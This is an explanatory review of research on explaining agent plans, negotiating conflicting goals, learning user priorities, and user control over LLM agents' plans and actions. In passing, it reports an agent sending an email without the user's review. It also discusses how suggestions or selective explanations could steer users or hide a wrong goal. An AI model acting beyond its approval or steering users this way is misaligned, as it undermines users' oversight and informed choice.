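A contrastive explanation addresses the alternative in the user's question, but not what the user already believes about the task. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) starts from those beliefs. In this account, a plan puzzles someone because their model of the task differs from the agent's. A model consists of the starting situation, the goal, and the available actions with their costs, requirements and effects.

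Let π be the agent's plan, M_R the agent's model and M_H the user's. C(π, M) is what the plan costs according to model M, and C*(M) is the cost of the cheapest plan in that model. The plan needs explaining when

C(π, M_R) = C*(M_R), but C(π, M_H) > C*(M_H).

The plan is the best one available under the agent's model but looks worse than necessary under the user's. The agent then searches for changes that each bring the user's model closer to its own, until it reaches a model M′ in which the plan is also the best available, so that C(π, M′) = C*(M′). The smallest set of changes that achieves this is the minimally complete explanation.

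In one worked example, a mobile robot called Fetch must carry a block to another place. Fetch has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives, because otherwise it can topple over. Its four-step plan is to pick up the block, tuck its arm, move, and put the block down. The user expects a three-step plan without the tuck and wonders about the extra step.

The user's model lacks three facts that are in the robot's: moving requires a tucked arm, moving requires a lowered torso, and tucking the arm also lowers the torso. The robot needs to tell the user only that moving requires a tucked arm. Once the user knows this, the three-step plan no longer works, and the robot's four-step plan is the shortest one that does.

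An explanation this short can fail when the user learns more. If the user later learns that moving also requires a lowered torso, but still doesn't know that tucking lowers it, the robot's plan will appear to lack a step. Chakraborti and colleagues define a stricter kind of explanation, called monotonic, which includes enough detail that no remaining difference between the user's model and the robot's can have this effect. Monotonic explanations take the user more effort to understand.

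The method assumes that the agent has the user's model in the same formal language as its own, and that the user can work out the best plan from a model as well as the agent can. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) calls the first assumption unrealistic for assistive robots, because users would have to spell out everything they believe about the task. It proposes using a language model to predict how the user's model differs from the robot's, based on the user's question and the robot's records. This makes the method more practical, but a wrong prediction could lead the robot to explain something the user already knew.

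Another approach doesn't require the user's model. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) treats the user's question as an extra constraint on the planning problem. Sarwar (2025), in *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems*, similarly produces a hypothetical plan and shows how it differs from the original. If someone asks the coffee agent why it didn't go to the shop, the planner can produce a plan that includes the shop, and the user can compare the price with that of the kitchen coffee.

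### An intelligible action can still be wrong

All these methods explain an action by the agent's goals, beliefs and preferences, any of which may be mistaken. If the user wanted good coffee for a guest, "I wanted kitchen coffee, and I prefer it to shop coffee" accurately explains a bad choice. The explanation makes the action understandable but doesn't show that it was right, and it may even make a poor choice seem more reasonable because the steps from goal to action are sound. The explanations also can't include anything that isn't in the tree, such as the designer's aims in building the agent.

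The main reason to include goals in explanations is that users can correct a mistake more easily when they understand it. A user who gets a cup of poor coffee might blame a broken machine, but if the agent explains that it ranks the kitchen above the shop, the user can tell it that quality matters more today. This works only if the explanation includes the part of the agent's reasoning that is wrong.

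Contrastive answers often leave out the goal, because they omit whatever the two options have in common. When the coffee agent is asked why it used its own card instead of a colleague's, it cites two facts about cards, and neither could reveal that it should have gone to the shop. If both options serve the same mistaken goal, the answer won't mention it. In Winikoff's experiment, the explanations that led to more trust would have given participants no chance to notice a wrong goal.

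Model reconciliation can also hide a wrong goal because, as *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) points out, the smallest explanation isn't always unique. In the earlier Lisbon example, one flight costs 90 euros plus 60 for a suitcase, and the other costs 120 with the suitcase included. The user thinks the agent is minimising the total price and expects it to pick the second flight, but it picks the first because it is minimising the advertised fare. If the agent also wrongly believes that the first airline carries suitcases free, either that belief or the wrong goal is enough to explain the choice, so the agent can cite the belief and leave out the goal.

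Either difference is enough to make the choice look optimal to the user. The agent could say that its goal is the lowest advertised fare, or that it believes the suitcase is free, which would make the first flight cost 90 euros in total. Each explanation changes one item, so the definition gives no reason to prefer either. But if the agent cites the suitcase, the user corrects the fee and expects the problem to be solved, while the agent keeps choosing the first airline because its goal is still the lowest advertised fare.

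Designers can deal with this case by having the agent state any difference in goals first, since Chakraborti and colleagues note that their search can penalize some changes more than others. They also allow for a user who rejects the explanation and asks for a change to the agent's model instead. This matters a great deal for goals because the user has more authority than the agent over what the trip is for, whereas a user who disputes how Fetch moves is probably wrong.

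When an explanation includes the goal, the user still has to compare it with what they asked for. Winikoff's materials seem to include an accidental test of this. In the last two scenarios, the drone had accepted a request to deliver supplies, but the full explanation gave its task as guiding the first responder. Participants who read this explanation were not significantly less confident that the drone had acted correctly than those who read none. The test is poor because the drone's actions did fit the delivery and nobody asked participants whether they had noticed the mismatch. A proper test would deliberately give an agent a wrong goal and count how many people noticed.

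Timing matters too, since a user who finds out only after the agent has bought the ticket that it had the wrong goal can only try to get a refund. In *Less Interaction But More Explanation*, a position paper without a user study, Jang and Sundar (2026) propose that LLM agents explain, before they begin, how they have interpreted the user's goal and which steps they plan to take. They argue that this is most useful when a mistake would have serious consequences. They also think that ChatGPT's agent mode shows more steps as it works than users can review, and suspect that this makes people less inclined to check them.

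## Negotiating when goals conflict

If an agent explains how it understands a goal before it starts, the user can object. Sometimes the agent has to object too, because some goals can't be met together. For example, a parent might ask an assistant to plan an afternoon and evening with shopping, a home-cooked dinner and a trip to the children's match, when the match is at the time the parent would have to cook. However well the agent explains its understanding, the parent has to give something up and needs a way to settle with the agent what that will be.

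### Who proposes, who refuses and who decides

The two could settle it through several kinds of exchange, which differ in what each side is allowed to do.

| Exchange | Who may propose a goal | Who may refuse | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | The user | Nobody, though the agent may fail | The user |
| Clarification | The user; the agent only asks what the user meant | The user, who can reject a reading | The user |
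| Negotiation | Both | Both | Both, by adopting the same goals |
| Persuasion | The speaker, who has already chosen the goal | The listener | The listener |

If the parent says "Skip the match" and the agent replans, the parent has given a command. If the agent asks whether reheating a frozen lasagne counts as cooking, it is clarifying. In a negotiation, the agent might propose eating before the match, the parent might refuse because the children won't be hungry yet, and either could then suggest something else.

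Persuasion can look just like negotiation because the parent is free to say no in both, but only a negotiating agent changes its proposals when it learns what the parent wants. If it had proposed a takeaway and then learned that the parent cares most about cooking at home, it would withdraw the idea. A persuading agent has already settled on the takeaway and would use the same information to find better arguments for it.

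Negotiation with a planning system is limited because the planner has no interests of its own and rejects goals only when no plan can achieve them together. The user makes the final choice, but needs to know exactly which goals conflict.

### Conflict sets and correction sets

Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, use the parent's afternoon to show how a planner can identify a clash. Call the goals S for shopping, C for cooking and M for the match. Two definitions do most of the work:

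- A minimal unsolvable subset is a set of goals that no plan can achieve together, although some plan can achieve any smaller set taken from it.
- A minimal correction set is a set of goals whose removal makes the remaining goals achievable, although removing only part of it would not.

Each goal is achievable by itself, and so are {S, C} and {S, M}. Cooking and the match are not achievable together, so the full set {S, C, M} isn't achievable either. The full set isn't minimal, because the clash remains when shopping is left out, so {C, M} is the only minimal unsolvable subset.

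Removing cooking (C) leaves shopping (S) and the match (M), which fit together. Removing M leaves shopping and cooking, which also fit. Removing both C and M would work but gives up more than necessary, and removing only S doesn't resolve the conflict. The minimal correction sets are therefore {C} and {M}.

Adding a visit to a grandmother, V, that takes up the only time for shopping, S, creates a second conflict, {S, V}, alongside {C, M}. A correction set has to include at least one goal from every conflict, or that conflict would remain. Taking one goal from each pair gives four correction sets: {C, S}, {C, V}, {M, S} and {M, V}.

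To choose among them, the parent needs to know how much each goal matters. Fouilhé and colleagues give the match a value of 3, cooking 2 and shopping 1. If the visit is worth 2, the options are:

| Goals given up | Goals kept | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking and shopping | Match and visit | 5 |
| Cooking and visit | Match and shopping | 4 |
| Match and shopping | Cooking and visit | 4 |
| Match and visit | Cooking and shopping | 3 |

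This parent should keep the match and the visit. A parent who valued cooking at 4 should keep cooking and the visit instead, for a total of 6. The planner would find the same four correction sets for both parents, since the sets depend only on what is possible.

Adding up the values also assumes that each goal is worth the same whatever happens to the others. If the fridge is empty, cooking without shopping may be worth nothing, and the third row would then be wrong. The sets are also only as complete as the planner's model of the task. For example, a neighbour might be willing to drive the children to the match, which would remove the first conflict. In Fouilhé and colleagues' tool, users can change the goals but not the available actions or the starting situation, so the parent could not propose this.

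### Asking the planner why not

In *A new approach to plan-space explanation*, Eifler, Cashmore and colleagues proposed using such conflicts to answer users who ask why a plan doesn't achieve some goal. The answer lists the goals the plan would have to drop to achieve it. If the plan includes the match and the visit, the answer to "Why not cook dinner?" is that the parent would have to give up the match.

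Fouilhé and colleagues added other questions, collected from interviews with prospective users at a manufacturing company. The wording of a question can change what the user learns. In their template version, the answer to "How can I cook dinner?" is that the parent would have to give up the match, but the answer to "Can I cook dinner?" is only that it is not possible. They defined "can" this way because human planners who gave sample answers never considered dropping a goal that the plan already met. A parent who asked only the second question might not realise that dinner was still an option.

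In *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations*, Eifler and Hoffmann (2020) ran the first user test of these explanations with only six participants, all planning researchers from their own group who already knew the method. The task was to deliver packages with two trucks and limited fuel. Each desirable feature of a plan, such as delivering a certain package, had a value from 1 to 3, and the maximum total was 14. Participants chose which features to require, saw the resulting plan and tried again, up to ten times. Only three of the six could ask why the plan lacked a feature.

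All three participants who could ask questions reached a total of 9, after 6.3 rounds on average. Of the three who couldn't, one quit after five rounds, and the other two used all ten and averaged a total of 8.5. The average for all three was 7.3. Eifler and Hoffmann urge caution about these numbers, and a half-point gap between three people and two proves very little. A later experiment by Eifler, Brandao and colleagues, with 100 crowd workers in each of three planning domains, provides better evidence. In *Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies*, they found that people with access to the explanations identified better trade-offs than people without them.

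### Putting the questions into ordinary language

Being able to ask questions helps only if people can think of them. In a pilot study by Fouilhé and colleagues, lay users often struggled to come up with questions. They asked only a narrow range of them and used the explanations less than the researchers had intended.

The researchers therefore put a language model between the user and the planner. One component translates the user's question into a formal one, the planning software computes the conflicts or corrections, and another component puts the result into ordinary language. A further component suggests up to three questions the user can click on.

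They tested this with 131 people recruited online, who planned a busier version of the parent's afternoon with 19 goals, 224 minimal conflicts and 313 minimal correction sets. Participants had 15 minutes to find the most valuable combination of goals they could. Sixty-six people could converse with the system or click on its suggestions. The other 65 chose from a fixed list of questions and received template answers. The study didn't include a group without explanations because the earlier crowd-worker study had already made that comparison.

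The two groups did about equally well. Those with the language model reached an average value of 20.8 out of 27, against 20.5 for those with templates, and the difference was not statistically significant. Ten people in the language-model group and nine in the template group found the best possible combination. The language-model group rated its explanations significantly higher on both questions about helpfulness. As with the displays on the robot arm, people felt more helped than their measured results would suggest.

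Within the language-model group, people who asked more questions tended to reach higher values (a correlation of 0.33), while the template group showed no such pattern. Asking more questions in conversation may have helped. But the researchers did not assign people to ask more or fewer questions, so more capable or motivated participants may have both asked more and reached higher values. The analysis also left out anyone who never used the explanations, so it can't show whether the suggestions helped people who would otherwise have asked nothing.

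The language model also adds another source of error. Fouilhé and colleagues checked 100 questions and found that the system had interpreted 91 correctly. They did not measure the accuracy of its summaries of the planner's answers. An inaccurate summary can misinform a user about a conflict even when the planner computed it correctly.

Participants in both this study and Eifler and Hoffmann's were told how much each goal was worth. Eifler and Hoffmann admit that this contradicts the premise of their method, that people's preferences are hard to elicit. Assigned values give researchers a clear measure of success, but participants then don't have to work out their own preferences. The parent in the example, by contrast, may not know how much the match matters until the planner proposes missing it.

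### Learning the user's priorities from the answers

Other researchers have worked on agents that must learn the user's priorities during the task. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) treats this as a game in which a person and a robot want the same outcome, but only the person knows what it is. The person therefore has a reason to act in ways that reveal it, and the robot has a reason to interpret those actions as hints.

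In their example, a cook wants soup but the robot believes the cook is making salad. Only salad needs spinach, and the cook waits instead of adding it. If the robot assumes that the cook acts as though the robot already knew the recipe, it learns too little from the wait to work out that the cook wants soup. A robot that expects the cook to give hints can infer that a cook who wanted salad would have added the spinach.

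The robot makes this inference with a model of how people choose:

P(a | θ) ∝ exp(βQ(a, θ))

Here P(a | θ) is the probability that a person with goal θ takes action a, and Q(a, θ) is the team's expected performance after that action, including the action's effect on the robot's beliefs. The number β measures how reliably the person picks good actions. When β is 0, the person chooses at random, and as β grows, the person becomes almost certain to choose the best action.

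In simulations with four recipes, the team cooked the right meal 97 per cent of the time when the robot expected hints and 46 per cent when it didn't (β = 5). With a much more erratic simulated cook (β = 1), the figures fell to 29 and 24 per cent. The method therefore depends heavily on the person behaving as the model predicts, and no real people took part.

To give good hints, the person also has to keep track of what the robot currently believes. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) points out that this may be too hard for people in some settings and proposes that the agent communicate its current understanding.

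Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment*, built and tested a system that does this. In the game, a human commander sends three robot scouts across an unknown map. The scouts have four goals: saving time, investigating suspicious devices, exploring the area and collecting resources. The commander receives a weight for each goal, and the weights add up to 100 per cent. The scouts don't know the weights, and the commander can't steer them directly.

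In each round, every scout proposes a move and explains it, and the commander accepts or rejects each proposal. Suppose one scout proposes the direct route and another proposes a detour to collect gold. If the commander accepts the first and rejects the second, the scouts have evidence that time matters more than resources. Three proposals allow eight possible replies, and the scouts also consider why a helpful commander would choose this one over the other seven. They then revise their estimate of the weights. A scout whose proposal the commander rejected acts on a new plan without asking again.

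*Aiming to Enhance Human-robot Collaboration with AI* (2023), an article from BIGAI, an institute that took part in the research, reports that the robots' estimate matched the commander's weights as early as a quarter of the way into the game. Participants needed until about halfway to form an accurate picture of that estimate. An agent can therefore learn the right goal well before the user can tell that it has. Yuan and colleagues also compared three types of explanation and found that some improved how people interacted with the robots without necessarily making people think the robots had understood them better.

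The scout game falls short of a full negotiation because the robots propose moves but have no goals of their own to defend, and the commander's weights stay fixed throughout. *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (2023) contrasts the game with teams in which the person and the robot each have their own way of scoring outcomes, and neither way is the true one. Even there, the study compares a robot that adopts the person's priorities with one that doesn't, so the two sides don't bargain.

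It is also unclear how much trust a robot gains by adopting those priorities. *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) reports simulations in which a mismatch in values between the robot and the person reduced trust only when the risk was high. *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) reports two studies with human participants. When the robot started with an informed guess about people's values, adapting to each person did not seem to improve trust or team performance, perhaps because a good first guess leaves little to improve.

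### Asking for the wrong thing

All these methods treat the user's input as evidence of what the user wants, but that input also reflects what the user believes about the agent. *Goal Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2023) gives the example of someone who asks a household robot for tea. The user imagines tea made with good leaves but doesn't think to mention them. The robot uses the nearest leaves, which are poor. It achieves the stated goal, but the user is disappointed.

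Asking "Is that all you want?" won't reveal what the user has left out, because the user would honestly say yes. People don't mention requirements they can't imagine the agent violating, such as that tea should contain water.

Mechergui and Sreedharan's solution is to ask the user for a plan as well as a goal. Suppose the user tells the robot to fetch a ladder, climb it, take the good leaves and make the tea. The user doesn't know that the robot can't climb ladders. But if the robot has a model of what the user believes, it can simulate the plan in that model and list everything that would be true at the end. There would be tea, it would contain good leaves, and the robot would have used a ladder. The user's real goal must be in this list.

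The robot then has to work out which items matter. It gives a higher probability to items that would make sense of the user's plan:

p(f) ∝ exp(−β|cost of the user's plan − cost of the best plan that includes f|)

The robot calculates both costs according to the user's beliefs, and β again reflects how rational the user is. Fetching a ladder would be wasted effort if the user only wanted tea, but it makes sense if the user wanted the good leaves. The plan would make just as much sense if the user wanted to use the ladder for its own sake, so the robot may have to ask whether the ladder matters. If the user says no, the robot can look for another way to get the good leaves.

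In tests on 25 standard planning problems, the method needed no questions in 13, because the robot could achieve everything on the list and didn't need to know which items the user cared about. It was far less practical on others. One problem took an average of 29 questions, and even the tea example took about four. A program supplied the answers, so the tests don't show whether real people would have answered correctly or tolerated the questions. Like model reconciliation, the method also makes the demanding assumption that a model of the user's beliefs is available.

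### Talking to a robot that is already moving

A robot can sometimes avoid this problem by letting the user correct it as it works. *Bidirectional Human-Robot Communication for Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) describes BRIDGE, a system that lets people change an assistive robot's position, speed or force by speaking to it. A language model interprets a remark such as "Move up a lot higher on my arm" and adjusts the planned movement. The robot then confirms the change aloud, or asks a question if the remark was unclear.

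Eighteen people aged 74 to 90 tried the system while a robot scratched their forearm, fed them applesauce and wiped their arm with a cloth. Each person did every task with three versions: the full system, one that made the changes silently, and one that paused when the person spoke but then carried on as before.

People rated the full system, in which the robot spoke, as more interactive than the silent one. They were also more confident that it had understood them and found it easier to tell what had changed, but they did not feel significantly more in control or more successful. All of them preferred the speaking version, although one said that the confirmations could become annoying over time.

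More troublingly, participants didn't always notice when they were using the version that ignored them. In the scratching task, where a sticker marked the target, they noticed that the robot wasn't responding and gave it very low ratings for success. In the wiping task, where they had asked for more or less force, they rated it highly, and the difference from the full system was not significant. Some said they had felt the force change when it hadn't. Users may believe a change they requested has happened when it hasn't, especially if the change is hard to perceive.

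BRIDGE combines command with clarification. The user adjusts part of the plan, namely how the robot scratches or wipes, and the robot never proposes doing something else. Wang and colleagues chose to have the robot ask open questions rather than suggest particular options, so that users would keep control over what to ask for.

### What people want to settle beforehand

Open questions work well when people know what they want to say, but in more complicated tasks they may want the agent to speak first. Goyal, Chang and Terry (2024), in *Designing for Human-Agent Alignment*, asked ten employees of a US technology company to imagine that an agent was selling a used camera for them online. The researchers generated more than 30 simulated negotiations between a selling agent and a buying agent, identified six kinds of failure, and showed participants a transcript of each. Participants thought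 aloud about what had gone wrong and what the agent should have done.

They wanted to settle a good deal more than the price:

- What the agent needs to know, such as whether the camera has scratches and whether the meeting place is near a subway station.
- How far it may go beyond its instructions, for example by agreeing to a phone call.
- How it should bargain, including whether it should lower the price over time.
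- How it should behave towards buyers, since rudeness or a broken promise could damage the seller's reputation.
- What it may ethically do, such as conceal that it is a bot.
- When it should contact the user and what it should report.

Much of this list concerns permissions and the plan, and participants disagreed about nearly all of it. When the agent accepted slightly less than the minimum price, one participant called this "breaking the rules and unacceptable", while another thought price negotiation should be more flexible. One participant wanted to take part in every conversation about selling a house but would let the agent handle the sale of a camera within set limits. These differences make it hard for a designer to choose one set of rules for everybody.

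All ten participants said that they couldn't foresee every situation, and they wanted the agent to propose limits and default settings for them to adjust. This is useful evidence about where people feel they need help, but the participants worked in technology, had no camera at stake and had just read six transcripts of agents failing. The researchers also didn't test whether such proposals would lead to an agent that served people better.

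### When a suggestion steers the choice

A proposal can help a user find a goal they would have endorsed anyway or lead them to one they would not have chosen. In the language-model group of Fouilhé and colleagues' study, the system had suggested 61.7 per cent of the questions, which shows how much influence suggestions can have. One frequent suggestion was to ask whether other goals could be added while keeping the current ones.

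The suggested question of what can be added favours whatever the user chose first, even though nobody designed it to do so. Suppose the parent starts with cooking and shopping, which are worth 3 together. The match clashes with cooking and the visit clashes with shopping, so nothing can be added. The parent may stop there, although swapping both goals would give a total of 5. Asking what would become possible without cooking would have revealed the match. There is no sign that the suggested question hurt participants overall, since their average result was no worse than that of the template group.

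Showing users everything doesn't stop the system from influencing them, because somebody has to decide which of the 313 correction sets to show first. Fouilhé and colleagues leave this selection to the language model, guided by examples from the designer, and a provider could use the same step to favour its own interests. Open questions like BRIDGE's put less pressure on users, but they are little use to people like those in the pilot study, who didn't know what to ask.

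To separate help from steering, an experiment would have to vary only which goals or questions the agent suggested, and none of the experiments described here did that. The planning studies are a good starting point, because the participants had known values that the planner and language models did not. Researchers could give two groups the same values but different suggestions, one set favouring the match and the other favouring dinner. If both groups ended up with the combination that was best for them, the suggestions would have helped them search. If each group drifted towards the goal its agent favoured and ended up with a lower total as a result, the agent would have steered them.

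The test is harder when people's preferences are real and still forming, because the researchers have no correct total to compare with. A parent who gives up cooking after the agent mentions the match may have discovered what matters most, or may have accepted the first solution on the screen. Researchers could still vary the order of the proposals and later show each parent the options they had not seen. If the choice changed with the order, or the parent regretted it after seeing the alternatives, it would be poor evidence that the negotiation had uncovered the parent's own goal.

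## Editing an agent's plan and approving its actions

Once a user and an agent have agreed on a goal, the agent still has many choices to make. If the traveller to Lisbon settles on "lowest total price, arriving by ten in the evening", the assistant must decide which sites to search, which fare to pick and when to pay. The user can try to influence those choices in advance by editing the plan, or one at a time by approving or overriding actions as they come up. Experiments with LLM agents give reasons to doubt that every extra chance to step in gives the user more control.

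### Three powers over an LLM agent

A user may be able to change the agent's goal, edit its plan, or approve and override individual actions. The traveller could ask the assistant to put rest before price, delete "search budget airlines" from its plan, or refuse a 120-euro payment.

Being able to approve an agent's actions, edit its plan or revise its goal doesn't mean a user can do the other two. For example, a user who can refuse a payment can prevent a bad purchase but can't make the agent look for a better flight. If the user rewrites the plan, the agent may still fill in the details of each step according to the old goal.

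Current products give users more control over steps than over goals. *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (Liang, Barik and colleagues, 2025) categorizes the features of agents that operate a screen by clicking and typing. The researchers, from Carnegie Mellon University and Apple, reviewed eleven such agents (counting desktop and mobile versions separately), including Anthropic's Claude Computer Use Tool, OpenAI's Operator and Magentic-UI. They also added some features they had only imagined.

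The taxonomy's list of user controls includes reviewing and editing the plan, taking part in replanning, and approving high-impact actions. While the agent is working, a user may be able to pause it, take over, demonstrate a step, or go back to an earlier one. The list has no separate control for changing the goal, which the taxonomy treats as part of the context of a request. A user who wants a different goal therefore has to send another message, which the agent may not interpret as a change of goal.

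Permission controls are prominent in coding agents, which edit files and run commands on a developer's computer. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes several of these controls, based on the providers' documentation. GitHub's Copilot CLI and OpenAI's Codex let a user approve one action or grant a broader permission that lasts for the session or longer. GitHub's cloud agent can save its work to a separate branch of a project but can't push changes directly to the main one. OpenAI also describes activity logs and settings that restrict where Codex can act. These controls concern what the agent may do and don't record the purpose of the work.

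*Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recommends that users and agents negotiate control as the task and its risks change. The researchers also rated nine deployed agents, including ChatGPT and Claude Code, from −2 (violates a principle) to 2 (follows it). The average score for remembering users' goals and values was −0.50. These ratings are the researchers' own judgements after about an hour and a half with each agent, so they are only rough evidence, but they are consistent with the taxonomy.

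### Trusting every plan

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) separately tested users' control over an agent's plans and over its actions. The agent ran on the language model GPT-3.5-turbo and worked in a simulation. It first wrote a numbered plan for each task, then turned each main step into a single action, such as creating an alarm for a certain time.

The 248 participants, recruited online, formed four groups of 60 to 64. In one group the agent planned and acted by itself. Another group could edit the plan, a third could intervene while the agent carried it out, and a fourth could do both. Participants who edited plans could add, delete, rewrite or split steps. Those who intervened during execution saw each action before it happened and could let it proceed, give feedback in words, or choose a different action and fill in its details.

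Everyone worked on the same six tasks in random order. The agent's initial plans were flawed for three of them (exchanging currency, repaying a credit card and booking a television repair) and good for the other three (setting alarms, booking flights and planning a week in Japan). For each task, participants said whether they trusted the plan to lead to a correct outcome. The researchers rated each plan from 1 to 5, where 5 meant that it covered every requirement and gave all the necessary details. They then calculated calibrated trust in the plan:

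CT = I(trust = yes and quality = 5) + I(trust = no and quality < 5)

The indicator I equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. A participant scores 1 for trusting a good plan or distrusting a flawed one, and 0 otherwise. The average over all participants is the share whose trust matched the quality of the plan.

When the agent planned and acted by itself, people's scores for judging the plans were 0.11, 0.21 and 0.10 on the flawed plans and 0.94, 0.87 and 0.81 on the good ones. The average was 0.51, but a person who trusted every plan without reading it would score 0.50, because half the plans were good.

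The scores for the individual tasks show that participants trusted flawed plans almost as often as good ones. A score of 0.11 on a flawed plan means that 89 per cent of people trusted it. On average, participants trusted the flawed plans 86 per cent of the time and the good ones 87 per cent of the time.

He and colleagues think the plans were convincing because they were clearly organised and covered most of what the task required. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)." Some flaws were also hard to recognise without knowing how the agent worked. The currency plan put two transactions in one step, but the agent could perform only one action per step, so it left one out. The tutorial had explained this rule, but a plan that mentions both transactions looks complete to an ordinary reader.

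Another weakness is that the formula scores participants' answers about the outcome against the researchers' rating of the plan, and the rating often did not match the outcome. The agent working alone got the right result 78 per cent of the time with the credit card plan, which counted as flawed, but only 6 per cent of the time with the Japan plan, which counted as good. A participant who trusted the credit card plan and distrusted the Japan plan would usually have been right about both outcomes, but would have scored 0 on both.

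He and colleagues also measured whether people trusted correct execution results and distrusted incorrect ones. Excluding plans that editing had made worse, the average score was between 0.64 and 0.66 in all four groups. In the currency task, 48 per cent of the participants who had left everything to the agent distrusted the result, although only 11 per cent had distrusted the plan. The missing transaction was evidently easier to notice after execution, but outside a simulation the agent would already have moved some of the money by then.

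### What the participants' changes achieved

A chance to intervene increases a user's control only if the mistake is visible at that point, the user notices it, the interface allows the right correction, and the user's correction is an improvement. Each of these conditions fails in at least one of the six tasks.

| Task | Initial plan | Calibrated trust in the plan, agent alone | Correct results, agent alone | With plan editing | With control over actions | With both |
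|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | Flawed | 0.11 | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Credit card | Flawed | 0.21 | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| Television repair | Flawed | 0.10 | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Alarms | Good | 0.94 | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Flights | Good | 0.87 | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Week in Japan | Good | 0.81 | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |

In the currency task, editing the plan helped because participants could split the overloaded step in two. Still, only 10 to 13 per cent of those who could edit the plan got the right result, compared with none of those who could not. Control over individual actions did not help, because participants could change the action on the screen but could not add one that the plan had left out.

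In the Japan task, editing the plan didn't help because it was already right. The agent went wrong later, when it chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Participants who checked each action could catch this, and about 23 per cent of them got the right trip. Across the whole experiment, about a third of the 717 top-rated plans still led to a wrong result, usually because the agent filled in a detail incorrectly or failed to produce a usable action.

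Users can make an agent's results worse, as they did in the alarm task. The agent succeeded 95 per cent of the time on its own but only 75 per cent with plan editing. When participants could control its actions, it succeeded 89 per cent of the time without plan editing and 82 per cent with it. Editing also lowered the average quality of the other two good plans and of the flawed television plan.

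The odd instructions might explain some of the damage in the alarm task. The user wanted an alarm at 7:30 every weekday morning, except on Thursday, when it should ring at 8:00 in the evening. If a participant thought "evening" was a mistake and changed it to "morning", the researchers would have counted the plan as worse, although a real user might have welcomed the change. This can't explain why the flight and Japan plans also got worse.

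Across all six tasks, the agent reached the right result 54 per cent of the time on its own, 47 per cent with plan editing, 53 per cent with user control over its actions and 56 per cent with both. These differences were not statistically significant. More involvement therefore did not reliably give users more control, if control means getting the outcome they want.

Being able to edit the plan did not teach participants when to trust the agent. Average calibrated trust in plans was 0.50 or 0.51 in every group, and in the alarm task it was significantly lower among people who could edit the plan. User involvement had no significant effect on how much people said they trusted the agent at the end.

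Participants felt more mental demand, time pressure and frustration when they edited plans. They also became less confident about whichever stage they had worked on. Their answers about trust show no sign that they lost confidence mainly in the flawed plans, where losing it would have been useful.

Most participants used the controls, so disuse does not explain the weak results. Of the 121 participants who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one, and 114 of the 124 who could intervene during execution did so. The most common structural edit was deleting a step, with 394 deletions compared with 183 additions and 126 splits. The interface did little to help participants predict what an edit would do, whereas the planners that explain conflicts between goals can show what users would give up by making a change. He and colleagues suggest showing the predicted action beside each step while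 the user is still editing. They also suggest having the agent do a trial run first, so that users can see the whole process and its outcome before deciding whether to change anything.

### Means and ends in the experiment

GPT-3.5-turbo is several generations behind the models that agents now use, so the success rates are weak evidence about current products. A better model would probably write fewer flawed plans, so users would have less to repair. They could still spoil a good plan, though, and might be less likely to notice a rare mistake. But a more capable agent might question a harmful edit, which the agent in this experiment could not do.

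The tasks also had no real consequences beyond a bonus of five pence for each good plan or correct result. The three flawed plans were all for the tasks that people in a pilot study had rated as riskier, so the experiment can't fully separate how people respond to a flawed plan from how they respond to a risky task.

The most important limitation for the argument about inspectable goals is that participants could not change the goals, which the researchers supplied and used to score the results. In the flight task, the user mentions an important meeting next Wednesday and then asks to fly from London to Amsterdam tomorrow morning and return tomorrow night. Unless tomorrow is Wednesday, the trip appears to miss the meeting. A careful assistant would ask about this, but a plan that followed the stated dates earned full marks.

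He and colleagues therefore tested how well users revise an agent's plan for reaching a goal, rather than the goal itself. People may well be better at revising goals, over which they have more authority than the agent. To judge the currency plan, participants had to know how the software turned steps into actions. The poor results for plan editing suggest caution about asking users to check technical details, but they don't show that users would be equally bad at correcting a goal.

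### What people want to approve

Users may want a say in an agent's action even when having one makes no difference to the result. In *Assistant or Actor?*, 20 computer science students used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read and write files, run commands and send messages. They asked it to find a payment deadline, email a professor, compare internship offers, plan two days of work and check which file to submit for a course. After each task, they rated on a five-point scale how much they trusted the agent and how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

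The students' average trust was lowest for the email task, at 3.10, compared with 3.80 to 3.95 for the other tasks. They also wanted to be asked first more for the email, with an average rating of 4.65, compared with 2.85 or less for every other task. OpenClaw had sent the email without showing it to them, and all 20 students named the missing confirmation as the riskiest part. One student had told the agent to send the email but still thought it should have paused for a review.

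The study introduces the term "delegation regret" for this reaction, in which people think the agent did the job competently but regret that it acted without their approval. It also occurred with smaller matters, as when eight students were surprised that the agent had saved their schedule as a file without mentioning it.

According to the study, the fact that the email was irreversible and visible to someone else mattered more than how much was at stake. Its main evidence is that students were comfortable with the submission check, which had the highest stakes. But in that task the agent only identified a file, and the student could check the answer before submitting anything, so the comparison is between advice and action. The email also got the lowest rating for success, 3.70 against at least 4.30 for the other tasks, so doubts about quality may have contributed to the low trust. All the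 students also did the tasks in the same order. The study is good evidence that these students wanted a preview, but it didn't test whether a preview would have led to better emails.

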